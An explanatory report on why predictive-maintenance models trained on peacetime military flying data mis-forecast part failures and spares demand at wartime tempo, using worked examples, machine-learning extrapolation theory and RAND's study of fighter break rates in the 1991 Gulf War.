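# Distribution shift in predictive maintenance: why models trained on peacetime operating data fail at high tempo

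## How maintenance models forecast failure from past use

Predictive maintenance means scheduling repair or replacement based on a forecast of failure, which engineers make from sensor data or maintenance records. Airlines, railroads and trucking companies use it to cut breakdowns, and the US Department of Defense has had a policy on it since 2002. The forecasts are based on past use, which for most military equipment is peacetime training. In war, the same equipment runs harder, for longer or in other places. The change can come within months, as it did for US aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. A large shift can leave a force with too few of some parts and too many of others.

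A "model" here is anything that turns records into a forecast, from a single division on a spreadsheet to a neural network. A neural network is a program with many internal numbers, which a computer adjusts until the program's outputs fit past examples.

### Three ways to decide when a part comes off

GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, uses a tire to explain three approaches to maintenance. Under reactive maintenance, the crew drives on the tire until it fails. A failure at speed may also damage the suspension and injure people. Under preventive maintenance, the crew replaces the tire every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition, and so throws away some good tires. Under predictive maintenance, the crew combines sensor readings with the history of earlier tires to replace this one shortly before it would fail. A single aircraft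 may use all three approaches on different parts, because sensors and analysis cost money.

The US services spend nearly $90 billion a year on weapon system maintenance, but as of 2022 they did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. Most of the successes they reported to GAO came from limited trials. GAO recommended that the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force set measurable goals for predictive maintenance and monitor the results, and it still listed those recommendations as open in January 2026. A service that does not track how accurate its forecasts are in peacetime will have trouble telling how much worse they get in war. Newer tools are still arriving. *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026) describes Monument, an AI system that identifies which parts reduce readiness most.

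### Forecasts for one unit and forecasts for a fleet

A forecast of remaining useful life uses sensor readings from a particular unit, such as temperatures, pressures and rotation speeds, to predict how many hours or flights that unit has left. Maintainers use the forecast to decide when to remove the unit.

A forecast of spares demand concerns a whole fleet. Mills, Nowak and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing Cost-Effective Readiness for the U.S. Air Force*, set out the rule that the service applies to parts whose failures it attributes mainly to flying:

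*failures in a future quarter = projected flying hours × (failures in the past two years ÷ flying hours in the past two years)*

The models predict how many parts will be needed, and the Air Force uses that number to decide how many spares to buy and how much repair capacity its depots need. Demand forecasts also guide what goes into a spares kit, the stock a unit takes so it can operate without resupply for a set time, often 30 days.

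Alerts from on-board sensors made up about 20 percent of the Air Force's predictive maintenance program, according to the defense news outlet C4ISRNET (2019). The other 80 percent came from decades of maintenance and supply records, which analysts use to estimate how long each type of part typically lasts and to schedule replacements up to two years ahead. The Air Force settled on that balance after trials on C-5 cargo aircraft, where supply problems made sensor alerts less useful because an alert helps little when no replacement part is in stock.

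### One pump, from record to work order

The KC-135, the Air Force's older refueling tanker, has engine-driven hydraulic pumps. In 2019, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AMC Planning Large Expansion of Predictive Maintenance Effort* listed these pumps among the parts chosen for the predictive maintenance program because their failures ground an aircraft longest. The pump figures below are invented, but the procedures are real.

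One method forecasts failure from sensor readings. Ürgen and Altınel (2026), in *Predictive Maintenance*, applied it to simulated engine data from NASA. Suppose instruments log a pump's pressure, temperature and internal leakage on every flight, and the pump fails on flight 400. The analyst rescales each reading to the range found in the training data, then cuts the history into overlapping windows of 50 flights. The analyst labels each window with the number of flights left when it ends, so the window covering flights 321 to 370 is labelled 30. The analyst caps the labels at 125, on the assumption that early wear does not yet shorten a part's life, so a window ending at flight 200 is labelled 125 rather than 200.

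Each labeled window is one training example. The computer adjusts the network until its outputs are close to the labels across all the examples. For a pump still in service, the analyst feeds in the latest 50 flights and gets a forecast of the flights remaining, say 28. Ürgen and Altınel treat any forecast below 30 flights as critical, so this one triggers a maintenance order. They chose 30 because they judge that a unit needs about that long to book the work, obtain the part and ground the aircraft.

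Planners can also use the fleet's records to forecast demand for the same pump. If crews removed 40 pumps over 20,000 flying hours in two years, the rate is 2 per 1,000 hours, so the forecast for a quarter with 2,500 planned hours is 5 pumps. If a war triples the flying to 7,500 hours, the forecast rises to 15. The formula accounts for the extra hours but not for changes in how the aircraft are flown, because it treats every hour the same.

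Removal rates vary from quarter to quarter even in peacetime. For one part from the KC-135's refueling boom, Mills and colleagues computed an average of 3.56 removals per 100 flying hours over eight quarters, with quarterly rates ranging from 2.7 to 6.1. For a part from the shop that handles F-15 head-up displays, the average was 13.6 and quarterly rates ranged from 6.4 to 25.8. Over those eight quarters, they found no discernible relationship between flying hours and removals for either part.

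Maintainers can also use records to set a replacement age for the parts on each aircraft. According to Mullen's *New maintenance program to save Fairchild, Air Force millions*, forecasters at Fairchild Air Force Base used 16 years of maintenance dates and flight hours, and the base soon had roughly 54 items to replace across a fleet of 44 tankers. Those years included the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so not every military data set is purely peacetime.

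### What a test on held-back records can measure

Analysts judge a model on test data, which are records they did not use to fit it. Ürgen and Altınel fitted their network to 100 simulated engines and tested it on 100 others, with a typical error (the root mean square) of 13.28 flights. The 15,731 training windows came from only 100 engine lives, and all the training and test engines ran under one operating condition at sea level. On a harder data set with six flight regimes, the error was 15.71 flights. Ürgen and Altınel cite this result as evidence that the approach generalizes, but the network had training data from the same six regimes. Neither figure measures the network's error in a regime absent from its training.

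Goodarzi, Schütze and Schneider (2025), in *Domain shifts in industrial condition monitoring*, tested several kinds of model on seven sets of sensor data, most of them from industrial machinery. When they held back random records for testing, every model was nearly perfect on five of the seven sets. When they held back a whole group, such as all records from one machine or one working condition, accuracy usually fell. The worst result came from a set of four electromechanical drives, where the models had to sort a drive into one of five stages of wear from its sound. They did little better than guessing on a drive missing from the training data.

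Some models did stay nearly perfect on two of the data sets, including one on bearings where the held-back group was an entire level of motor load, so a change of conditions does not always make a model fail. The paper also notes that the data sets were not designed to study shifts, so the size of each shift is unclear. Still, the results suggest that testing a military fleet's model on a random sample of held-back training flights can show how it handles other training flights, but very little about how it would handle combat.

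The NASA simulation supplies run-to-failure data, which follow each training unit from healthy condition to failure. Working fleets produce many censored records, which end before failure because, for example, a crew replaced the part early. In a hypothetical group of ten pumps with a fixed replacement age of 1,000 hours, four fail, at 600, 700, 800 and 900 hours, and six are removed in working order at 1,000. Discarding the six gives an average life of 750 hours, and counting them as failures gives 900. Both figures are too low because the six had life left. Statistical methods for censored data use the fact that each of the six lasted at least 1,000 hours. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour, the estimated average life would be total hours divided by failures, 9,000 ÷ 4, or 2,250 hours. That is probably too long for a pump that wears out with age.

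Predictive maintenance adds to the problem because when a part is successfully replaced early, nobody sees it fail. The 166th Airlift Wing's *The Air Force's Crystal Ball* describes one remedy, checking whether each part was removed because it failed or because of a forecast. On the wing's older C-130s, maintainers have to enter the data by hand. Fleet formulas often don't make this distinction clearly. In practice, the Air Force's rule counts removals as "failures", though a removed part may turn out not to be broken.

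### How wartime use differs

Operating tempo is how intensively a force uses its equipment. For aircraft, it is usually measured in sorties or flying hours per aircraft per day, where a sortie is one flight from take-off to landing. Peacetime hours go mostly to keeping crews ready for combat, and some go to air shows, ferrying aircraft, and testing weapons and tactics. Planners base the total largely on the number of pilots they have to train, and Mills and colleagues note that some plans had left out deployments altogether.

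War changes how aircraft are flown as well as how much. Sorties may be several times longer, so engines run for more hours per take-off and landing. A fighter that spends its training flights in hard turns may spend its combat flights cruising to a distant target and back, which is easier on some parts. Heavier loads of fuel and weapons strain tires, landing gear and engines, and heat, dust and salt cause kinds of wear that a temperate home base does not. Crews also defer repairs that aren't needed for the next mission. Some of these changes make failures more likely and others make them less likely, so no single correction factor would turn a peacetime forecast into a wartime one.

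High tempo also affects the people doing the maintenance. In the early 1980s, US air forces in Europe raised their peacetime flying hours beyond what their maintenance units could support. GAO's 1985 report *Flying Hours for U.S. Air Forces in Europe Exceeded Logistical Support Capability* found that units put off maintenance training and had problems with the quality of flight-line work. It also found that they were short of parts, so they drew on war reserves and took them from idle aircraft.

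Covariate shift is a kind of distribution shift in which the inputs change but their relation to failure stays the same. For example, the tanker's pump runs hotter in the desert than it ever did at home, but a given temperature wears it equally fast in both places. Goodarzi and colleagues list changes in load, speed, temperature and pressure as typical causes in industry. In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and failure changes, or the meaning of a recorded failure does. Sand in the hydraulic fluid may wear out a pump whose pressure and temperature readings look the same as at home. Or a crew short of time may leave in place a leaking pump that it would have replaced in training, so the records show no removal.

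Which term applies depends partly on the instruments. If a sensor measures contamination in the fluid, the sand changes one of the model's inputs, and a model trained on enough examples of dirty fluid could account for it. Without that sensor, the same readings now correspond to a shorter life.

### What a wrong forecast costs

The two kinds of forecast err in opposite directions, because a force that overestimates how long its pumps will last will underestimate how many it needs.

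| Forecast | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining useful life | Crews replace sound parts, wasting money and labor | Parts fail in use, costing missions and possibly lives |
| Spares demand | Parts run short and aircraft wait for repair | Unneeded stock ties up money |

For a single engine, overestimating its life is the dangerous error, and NASA's scoring rule penalizes it more heavily than underestimating. Let *d* be the predicted life minus the actual life, in flights. A late prediction (*d* of zero or more) receives a penalty of e^(*d*/10) − 1, and an early one receives e^(−*d*/13) − 1. A prediction 20 flights late is penalized 6.4 points, and one 20 flights early is penalized 3.7. At 50 flights, the penalties are 147 and 46. Because the penalties grow exponentially, a few very late predictions can ruin an otherwise good score. Ürgen and Altınel used the rule only to grade their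 network. They trained it to minimize squared error, which penalizes early and late predictions equally.

The effects of a wrong demand forecast are harder to measure. Mills and colleagues estimated that holding stock bought for hours the Air Force never flew cost only $2 million to $4 million a year, though overestimated hours could tie up hundreds of millions of dollars of budget in a single year. They found no statistically significant link between errors in planned flying hours and aircraft grounded for lack of parts. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary years, when errors in planned hours mostly ran at 5 to 15 percent, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if flying hours tripled.

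Demand forecasts can also be poor for reasons unrelated to tempo, and an analyst has to account for these before attributing a bad wartime forecast to distribution shift. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Reliability of Army Spare Parts Forecasts* (2023) examined Army repair depots' forecasts of the parts they would need in fiscal 2021. By the Army's own measure, the forecasts averaged 20 percent accuracy. They overstated the need for some parts by $202 million, while the Army ordered $148 million of other parts that it had not forecast. In one case, a faulty parts list inflated the forecast for a tank's shock absorber housings to 415, when 232 were ordered. In another, a depot spent $2.8 million on parts to build an item it could not get from stock.

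Mistakes in forecasting demand are also slow to correct. GAO's *The Air Force Can Improve Its Forecasts Of Aircraft Spare Parts Requirements* (1984) describes an F-15 part that took three and a quarter years to obtain. The Air Force had multiplied past demand by 1.211 to allow for one year of planned growth in flying. The auditors counted growth over the whole wait and got a multiplier of 1.346. When waits are that long, the parts in stock at the start of a war are those planners ordered years earlier, for the flying they expected then.

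## Theory: why a good fit to routine use does not carry over to hard use

A forecast built for one pattern of flying can be wrong for another even when the records are complete and the calculations are correct. Fitting a model to past flights constrains its output only for the loads, temperatures and missions that those flights covered. Outside those conditions, the output depends on the form the analysts chose, such as a straight line or a neural network, and many forms fit the same peacetime records about equally well. The forecast can fail in several ways, and most of them can occur together in a single war.

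### Damage that grows faster than load

Fatigue is the gradual growth of cracks in a part under repeated load. Suppose the damage done in one flying hour grows as the fifth power of the load:

*damage per hour = (load ÷ normal load)^5*

If an hour at normal load does 1 unit of damage and a part fails after 1,000 units, the part lasts 1,000 hours at normal load. If damage per hour rises with the fifth power of load, an hour at 20 percent above normal load does 1.2^5 = 2.49 units, and the part lasts about 402 hours. The exponent of five is illustrative, since real values depend on the part and its material. With an exponent of three, the part would last about 579 hours, and with an exponent of eight, about 233 hours.

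A higher tempo shortens the part's calendar life further. An aircraft that flies 4 hours a day at normal load uses up the part in 250 days. If the aircraft flies 8 hours a day at 20 percent more load, the part lasts about 50 days. A planner who corrects only for the extra hours would expect 125 days.

Suppose the analyst does not know the fifth-power law and fits a straight line to peacetime flights, all with loads within 5 percent of normal. The fitted line is very close to *1 + 5 × (relative load − 1)*.

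| Load relative to normal | True damage per hour | Damage from the line | True life, hours | Life from the line, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 1,292 | 1,333 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.05 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 784 | 800 |
| 1.20 | 2.49 | 2.00 | 402 | 500 |
| 1.50 | 7.59 | 3.50 | 132 | 286 |

Inside the training range, the line and the curve differ by at most 0.03 units. Real removal rates vary far more than that between quarters, as the rate for the KC-135 boom part did, so a test on held-out peacetime flights would be very unlikely to show which one is right. At 50 percent overload, the line predicts more than twice the true life.

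The curve also matters when the average load stays the same. If an aircraft spends half its hours at 20 percent above normal load and half at 20 percent below, its average load is normal, but its average damage is (2.49 + 0.33) ÷ 2 = 1.41 units an hour. The part lasts about 710 hours, while a model that uses average load as its input would still predict 1,000 hours. At a steady 20 percent below normal load, which a fighter might approach on long cruising flights, the part would last more than 3,000 hours.

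### What neural networks do beyond their training range

A neural network can follow the fifth-power curve, so it fits the training flights better than a straight line does. Outside the training range, though, the output of a very common kind of network also approaches a straight line. This kind is built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the output becomes linear in this way along any direction away from the origin, for idealized two-layer networks of infinite width. Their experiments with ordinary networks gave the same result. Straight lines matched the outputs almost perfectly (R² above 0.99) nearly as soon as the inputs left the training range.

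In the fatigue example, a network might follow the curve up to 5 percent overload and then continue in a straight line at the slope it had there. It would predict 2.19 units of damage at 20 percent overload and 4.01 at 50 percent. Both predictions are closer than the fitted line's, but 4.01 is still about half the true value.

Networks with different activation functions make different errors outside their training range. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three small networks on the curve *x*² between −3 and 3, then ran them from −6 to 6. All three matched the curve almost exactly inside the training range and diverged from it immediately outside. The ReLU network roughly followed the line 6*x* − 9, which gives 27 at *x* = 6 instead of the true value of 36. The network of sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side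 and 23 on the other. The network of GELU units, a smoother relative of the ReLU, stayed closest to the curve as far as 6, but at *x* = 200 it gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

Networks with many inputs, such as readings from dozens of sensors, may instead drift toward a constant output as the inputs become less familiar. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments on eight data sets in which this happened, and the constant was close to the single value that gives the lowest average error in training. For a maintenance model trained on squared error, that value would be the average remaining life in the peacetime records. Rocha and colleagues consider this in some respects more dangerous than a line that continues to extreme values, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible, middling number. A maintainer would question a forecast of minus 40 remaining flights but probably not one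 of 60.

Training on more peacetime flights does little to improve predictions for hard use. When Rocha and colleagues raised the number of training points from 5 to 150 and kept the network the same size, the error inside the training range, from −3 to 3, fell about eightfold. But all the added points lay within that range, so they could improve the network's slope at the edge but could not make it curve beyond.

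### Hours, sorties and landings as stand-ins for wear

A fleet formula that gives every flying hour, sortie or cycle equal weight works as long as the flying stays uniform. A cycle is one repetition of whatever wears the part, such as a landing or an engine start.

Suppose an aircraft wheel wears only at take-off and landing. In peacetime every sortie lasts two hours, and crews replace one wheel per 100 landings, or 5 per 1,000 flying hours. In wartime the aircraft fly 3,000 hours in six-hour sorties. The peacetime hourly rate gives a forecast of 15 replacements, but the aircraft land only 500 times, so crews need 5 if nothing else changes. For a pump that wears with every hour it runs, a forecast per sortie would be wrong in the other direction. Each sortie now causes three times as much wear, so the forecast would provide only a third of the pumps needed.

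The peacetime records cannot show which measure is right. Suppose a part needs *a* replacements per 1,000 flying hours because of running time, plus *b* per 1,000 landings. If every sortie lasts *h* hours, the total per 1,000 flying hours is *a + b/h*. When every peacetime sortie lasts two hours, analysts can estimate only the sum *a + b/2*, so a part with *a* = 5 and *b* = 0 has the same record as one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 10. With six-hour sorties, the first part still needs 5 replacements per 1,000 flying hours, but the second needs only 1.67. Analysts can separate the two effects if sortie lengths vary enough, and researchers have looked for them in records of some 700,000 sorties.

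The longer sorties cause a concept shift for a model that uses only hours, but only a covariate shift if the model also uses landings.

### Failures that the records do not contain

A part can fail in several ways, and the records mostly show the failure that happens soonest. For example, a pump's seal might wear out after 1,000 hours at normal load, while its housing would crack after 3,000. Crews replace the whole pump when the seal wears out, so the records contain no cracked housings. Seal life falls in proportion to load, but housing life falls with the fifth power of load. At 50 percent overload, the seal would last 667 hours and the housing only 395. A model that predicted seal life exactly would therefore overestimate the pump's life by about 70 percent.

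No training method can rule this out from the old records alone. Zhao (2026) gives a short proof in *From Approximation to Emergence*. To illustrate the proof, suppose that dust either has no effect on pumps or halves their life. A fleet that trains at a dust-free base would produce the same records in either case, no matter how many it collected. Any training method would therefore produce the same model, and its forecast for dusty flights would be wrong in at least one of the two cases. An analyst also cannot use the old data to estimate how much the relation between inputs and failure has changed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) explains that where there are no training records, there is no well-defined old relation to compare with the new one.

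The proof assumes that nobody knows anything else about dust. Engineers often know more from laboratory tests or other fleets, and that knowledge may rule out one of the two cases.

A model that classifies faults typically divides a total probability of 1 among the fault types in its training data. It therefore gives an unfamiliar fault one of those familiar labels, and Zhao notes that the probability attached to the label can be high.

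### Early replacement

Replacing parts early also keeps failures out of the records. Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction*, calculated how much information early replacement can remove. In one of their cases, which they regard as typical of bearings, damage grows as the cube of a part's age (this exponent is separate from the effect of load). Halfway through its life, such a part has only an eighth of its final damage, so its sensor readings have barely begun to change.

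If damage grows as age to the power β and crews remove every part after a fraction *c* of its life, the records keep a fraction *c*^(2β−1) of the information about the part's condition. With β = 3, removal at half of life keeps about 3 percent, so an analyst would need 32 times as many records to make up the loss. Removal at 80 percent of life keeps about a third. The exponent for forecasting the time of failure is 2β + 1, so removal at half of life would require 128 times as many records. The first formula gives a much smaller loss for parts that deteriorate quickly at first and slowly later. Batteries age this way, but when Le and Nguyen compared the formula with published battery results, it overstated how well early readings predict failure.

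These calculations assume that removal does not depend on a part's condition. In practice, crews often remove a part because it looks bad, and that can mislead a model more seriously. Suppose crews pull every pump whose leakage passes a set limit. The records then contain no in-service failures above the limit, so a model trained to predict in-service failures may assign a low risk to heavily leaking pumps. If a war forces crews to leave those pumps in place, the pumps begin to fail without warning from the model.

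Shortages can also keep parts in service past any age in the records. The ten hypothetical pumps were due for replacement at 1,000 hours, and the estimate of their average life, 2,250 hours, assumed that the risk of failure is the same in every hour. If crews short of spares run their pumps to 1,500 hours, the forecast for the last 500 depends entirely on that assumption.

### When mission and base vary together

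Suppose a fleet has two bases. At the desert base, crews practice low-level bombing, and pumps last 600 hours. At the coastal base, crews fly high-altitude patrols, and pumps last 1,000 hours. The difference could come from the heat, the low flying or both. The records cannot separate these effects because heat and low flying always occur together, a problem statisticians call confounding. A model based on either explanation therefore fits the records perfectly. This does no harm until a war sends the patrol aircraft to fly the same high-altitude missions from the desert. Their pumps will then last 600 hours if heat was the cause, but 1,000 if low flying was.

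Missing combinations of inputs cause errors even when the true relation is a straight line, the easiest case for a ReLU network. Xu and colleagues proved that such networks recover a straight-line relation if the training data extend in every direction, so that all combinations of high and low inputs occur. In their experiments, errors outside the training range were much larger when they held one input constant or restricted some inputs to negative values. They compare such restricted data to photographs in which camels appear only in deserts.

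A network may also learn to use the less reliable of two inputs because it is easier to fit. The following example is from Zhao, with invented numbers. Suppose a wear measurement always shows whether a pump is about to fail, and a code for the aircraft's home base happens to match the answer in 95 percent of training cases. A model that relies on the code will be right 95 percent of the time in any peacetime test. If units change bases and the match falls to 10 percent, the model's accuracy will also fall to 10 percent. Zhao points out that if the match is equally strong in all the training data, the analyst cannot tell from those data that it is unreliable.

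Sensor readings from a single aircraft can mix causes in the same way. Su and Fang (2026), in *A Multi-head Attention Fusion Network for Industrial Prognostics under Discrete Operational Conditions*, treat each signal as the sum of a steady trend from wear, shifts from operating conditions, and random noise. An engine's exhaust temperature, for example, rises with both wear and power. If all the training flights used similar power, a model could attribute every rise to wear. High-power combat flights would then cause false alarms, while low-power cruising could hide real wear. Su and Fang warn that models that ignore operating conditions may overestimate remaining life.

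### A limit on the error, term by term

Theorists have tried to put a ceiling on how badly a model can do after a shift. Le and Nguyen state one for remaining useful life:

*error in new conditions ≤ training error + estimation error + shift penalty + adaptability*

In symbols, for a model *h* that analysts train under conditions π and use under conditions π′:

*R*_π′(*h*) ≤ *R̂*_n(*h*) + O(*B*²√(*p*/*n*)) + *d*_H(π, π′) + λ*

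The training error, *R̂*_n(*h*), is the average squared difference between forecast and actual remaining life in the training records.

The estimation error accounts for chance variation in a limited sample. The O means "at most some constant times," ignoring slowly growing factors. *B* is the cap on forecast life (125 flights in the NASA engine tests), *p* measures how flexible the family of models is, and *n* is the number of complete run-to-failure histories. Cutting 100 engine lives into thousands of windows still gives an *n* of 100.

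The shift penalty measures how different the two sets of conditions are for this family of models. Zhao explains a version for yes-or-no predictions. For each pair of models in the family, it compares how often the two disagree in the old conditions and in the new ones. The penalty depends on the largest change across all pairs. The fatigue curve and the straight line behave like a pair with a large change, since they nearly agree within 5 percent of normal load but are far apart at 50 percent overload. Calculating the penalty requires input data from the new conditions but no failure records from them. However, *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that the penalty may be hard to estimate in practice, because it requires a search for the worst case.

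The adaptability term, λ*, is the smallest combined error that any single model in the family can achieve across both sets of conditions. In the version for yes-or-no predictions, it is zero if the same rule holds in both and the family contains that rule. For the wheels, a formula based only on hours would need a rate of 5 in peacetime and 1.67 in war. The best compromise, 3.33, is wrong by 1.67 in each. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes Ben-David and colleagues as concluding that, when this term is large, training only on the old conditions cannot be expected to produce a good model for the new ones. Calculating the term requires failure records from the new conditions, which a force does not have when a war begins.

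The limit assumes that lifetimes fall between a fixed minimum and maximum, that forecasts have a cap, and that the training histories are independent draws from one fleet. Aircraft that share a base, a maintenance crew or a bad batch of parts are not fully independent. Le and Nguyen prove their result for the case without a shift. They give the version with a shift when discussing their paper's limitations, and cite earlier work without proving it themselves. This version is therefore more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a formula for calculating an error measured in flights.

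A high limit on the error also does not prove that a model will fail. For a typical network trained on 100 of the NASA engines (*p* = 320), the full formula for the estimation error gives about 29,000 squared flights at 95 percent confidence. But when lives and forecasts are both capped at 125 flights, the squared error cannot exceed 125², or 15,625. The limit would therefore allow any result, even with no shift, while a published network of this kind had an error of about 16 flights, or roughly 260 squared flights. Le and Nguyen get usable numbers only after rescaling the formula to match published results. A large shift penalty means that the theory no longer guarantees a small error, but the actual error could still be small.

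Le and Nguyen suggest that building physical laws into a model may shrink the penalty. If analysts require damage to follow a certain type of curve, they remove every model that breaks the rule. The penalty depends on the largest change in disagreement between any two models, which can only fall or stay the same when models are removed. If the same physics applies in peace and war, only the speed at which each unit moves along the curve differs. But a wrong law may exclude the best model and so raise the adaptability term. Le and Nguyen calculate that, even without a shift, assuming steady wear when damage grows as the cube of age leaves an error of about 28 percent of the average life, which more data cannot remove. Direct evidence for the benefit is also scarce, because studies almost never test such models on truly new conditions, according to the review *Physics-Informed Machine Learning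 in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026).

### When a shift does no harm

Some changes in operating conditions do not affect wear. A war may move much of the flying from day to night without affecting a hydraulic pump. A model that does not use the time of day will then be as accurate as before, but a neural network that uses it could make wrong predictions if it was trained only on daytime flights, because its training would not have determined how it responds to night flights.

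A war may also bring a new mix of familiar conditions. If peacetime flying included some long, heavy sorties and the model is accurate for them, it stays accurate when they become more common. If the model is a compromise that fits the common flights best, analysts can give the rare ones more weight in training. If heavy sorties rise from 5 percent of flights to 50 percent, they would count each heavy sortie in the training data ten times as much. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) summarizes earlier work showing that this correction is useful when the model has the wrong form and unnecessary when it has the right one. Weighting cannot help with loads that no training flight reached. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) notes that a mismatch between training and use can occasionally improve results,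 though it usually makes them worse.

A model can also be right outside its training range if it has the right form. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, which chooses the parameter values that make the observed records most probable. They proved that if the model's form includes the true relation and that relation stays the same, no method beats maximum likelihood fitted to the old data alone by more than a constant factor. This result no longer holds when the form is wrong.

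Even the best available method can be imprecise. Suppose an analyst knows that fatigue damage follows a power of the load, but can tell from the peacetime flights only that the exponent is between 4 and 6. At 5 percent overload, the damage is between 1.22 and 1.34 units an hour, which is close enough for most purposes. At 50 percent overload, it is between 5.1 and 11.4 units an hour, and the forecast life ranges from 88 to 198 hours. In Ge and colleagues' formula, the error grows when forecasts for the new conditions depend heavily on parameters that the old data barely determine.

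The form also has to hold all the way to the new conditions, and engineers cannot confirm this from peacetime records. Rocha and colleagues give the example of a sawtooth line with fifty teeth. A ReLU network could represent it exactly, but if the training data cover only three teeth, the network will not reproduce the other forty-seven. Similarly, a pump seal might wear in proportion to temperature up to 120°C, then soften and wear much faster. If the seal never exceeded 110°C on training flights, a straight line would fit the records perfectly. To find the change at 120°C, engineers would need tests at higher temperatures or knowledge of the seal's material.

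## Aircraft breakdowns in the 1991 Gulf War

During the Gulf War, part of the US fighter force fought while the rest kept training at home, so analysts could compare aircraft of the same type over the same months. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US Air Force began moving fighters to Saudi Arabia and nearby countries. Their crews patrolled and trained for about five months during the buildup, called Desert Shield. The air war, Desert Storm, began on the night of January 16, 1991.

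*United States Air Force Fighter Support in Operation Desert Storm* (Pyles and Shulman, 1995), a study for the research organization RAND, followed ten types of aircraft from August 1990 to February 1991. Its "fighters" include attack, reconnaissance and radar-jamming aircraft. Its main measure is the break rate, the share of sorties after which an aircraft needs repair before its next mission. After every sortie, the crew graded the aircraft Code 1 if it could fly again at once, Code 2 if it had a fault that could wait, and Code 3 if it was broken. The break rate counts only Code 3, so it depends on the crew's judgment as well as the aircraft's condition.

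During the air war, deployed fighters averaged 1.0 sorties per aircraft per day, compared with 0.51 for fighters at home. The deployed fighters flew 3.7 hours a day, compared with 0.8 at home, so their average sortie lasted more than twice as long.

### What analysts expected

The Air Force's planning models assumed that repairs and demand for parts would rise in proportion to flying, so more aircraft would stand idle waiting for maintenance or parts.

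Other analysts expected faults per sortie to fall, because they had seen this happen in peacetime exercises. *Using Sorties vs. Flying Hours to Predict Aircraft Spares Demand* (Sherbrooke, 1997) cites a 1981 exercise, Coronet Eagle, in which the break rate was 7.1 percent, compared with 12.5 percent at the home base. Several factors may explain the lower rate. Units may take their most reliable aircraft to an exercise, and well-trained crews may overlook small faults when the mission matters. Some faults occur when crews switch on the power or change altitude, so a longer flight adds few of them. Busy units also have less time for ground inspections, which can uncover faults and sometimes cause them.

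Neither expectation proved correct in the Gulf. For eight of the ten types, deployed aircraft had about twice as many breaks per sortie during the air war as aircraft at home had during the buildup. Since they also flew about twice as many sorties, urgent repairs per aircraft roughly quadrupled. Even so, most types lost less than five percentage points of availability when the air war began, though the F-4G, EF-111A and F-117A lost more than ten. Emergency resupply kept parts coming, and maintainers worked twelve-hour days, six days a week, with few other duties. Pyles and Shulman estimate that this work schedule and the lack of other duties alone tripled maintainers' working capacity.

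The proportional rule did better on average than Pyles and Shulman suggest, if planners applied it to flying hours. Hours per aircraft rose by a factor of about 4.5 and breaks by a factor of about four, so breaks per flying hour changed little. But the rule made large errors for individual aircraft types. The F-117A went from 12 sorties a month to 19, and from 1.5 hours per sortie to 5.2, so its flying hours rose by a factor of about 5.5. If its breaks per sortie doubled, its total breaks rose by a factor of only about 3.2. The F-15C's break rate, however, at least doubled in August, when most deployed fighters were flying only slightly more than in peacetime.

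### Ten types, several patterns

An abort, in the last column below, is a scheduled sortie that never takes off or that returns without completing its mission.

| Aircraft | Break rate of deployed units | Abort rate of deployed units |
|---|---|---|
| F-15C (air combat) | Two to three times the home rate from August | Rose soon after deployment |
| F-15E (strike) | No surge until the air war | Rose as the air war approached |
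| F-16C (mainly attack) | Below home at first, above it from October | Rose soon after deployment |
| A-10 (ground attack) | Above home at once, with the gap narrowing later | About the same as at home |
| F-4G (attacks on radars) | Above home in the buildup, higher in the air war | Probably rose |
| RF-4C (reconnaissance) | Rose with the air war | Rose soon after deployment |
| EF-111A (radar jamming) | Below home in six of seven months | Mostly below home |
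| F-111E (bombing) | Little changed | Below home |
| F-111F (bombing) | Above home in the buildup and the air war | Rose as the air war approached |
| F-117A (stealth attack) | Above home in the buildup, higher in the air war | Rose soon after deployment |

Much of the timing of breakdowns followed how crews were using the aircraft. The F-15Cs began patrolling near the Kuwaiti border as soon as they arrived, with live weapons and nearly every system running, whereas a training flight at home often uses only some of those systems. The F-16Cs arrived under tight restrictions because the host countries did not want low-level flying or practice bombing. The F-16Cs' weapon systems went largely unused, and their crews reported few breaks. In October, commanders allowed combat-style training and then organized mass practice raids, and the F-16C's break rate climbed.

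The 19 deployed F-111Es flew from Turkey and arrived after the war had started. In peacetime, their crews practiced flying low to avoid radar, and the equipment that guided them over hills was a major cause of breakdowns. Over Iraq, they bombed from high altitude and did not need that equipment. Pyles and Shulman think crews would probably not have noticed if it had failed. The air at that altitude was also smoother and less dusty.

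Some of the comparison groups were very small. Only three of the deployed units' F-4Gs remained at home by February, and fewer than a dozen of their F-111Fs did from December onward. Units also tended to send their more experienced maintainers to the Gulf, and as war approached they stripped parts from home aircraft to fill the deployed units' kits. Home aircraft in those last months therefore did not represent normal peacetime operation well. Pyles and Shulman avoid part of this problem in their main finding by comparing wartime rates with home rates from the buildup.

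### Wear and reporting in the F-117A records

Pyles and Shulman give four causes for the higher break rates. Crews graded the same faults more severely. Sorties put more physical stress on the aircraft. Crews made fuller use of mission systems that they rarely needed in training. Crews and maintainers also raised their standards for how well an aircraft should work.

Of these causes, only physical stress is ordinary wear. Stricter grading and higher standards are a concept shift because they change what people record as a failure. Heavier use of mission systems could involve either, because running a radar for longer may wear it out or reveal a fault it had before the aircraft deployed.

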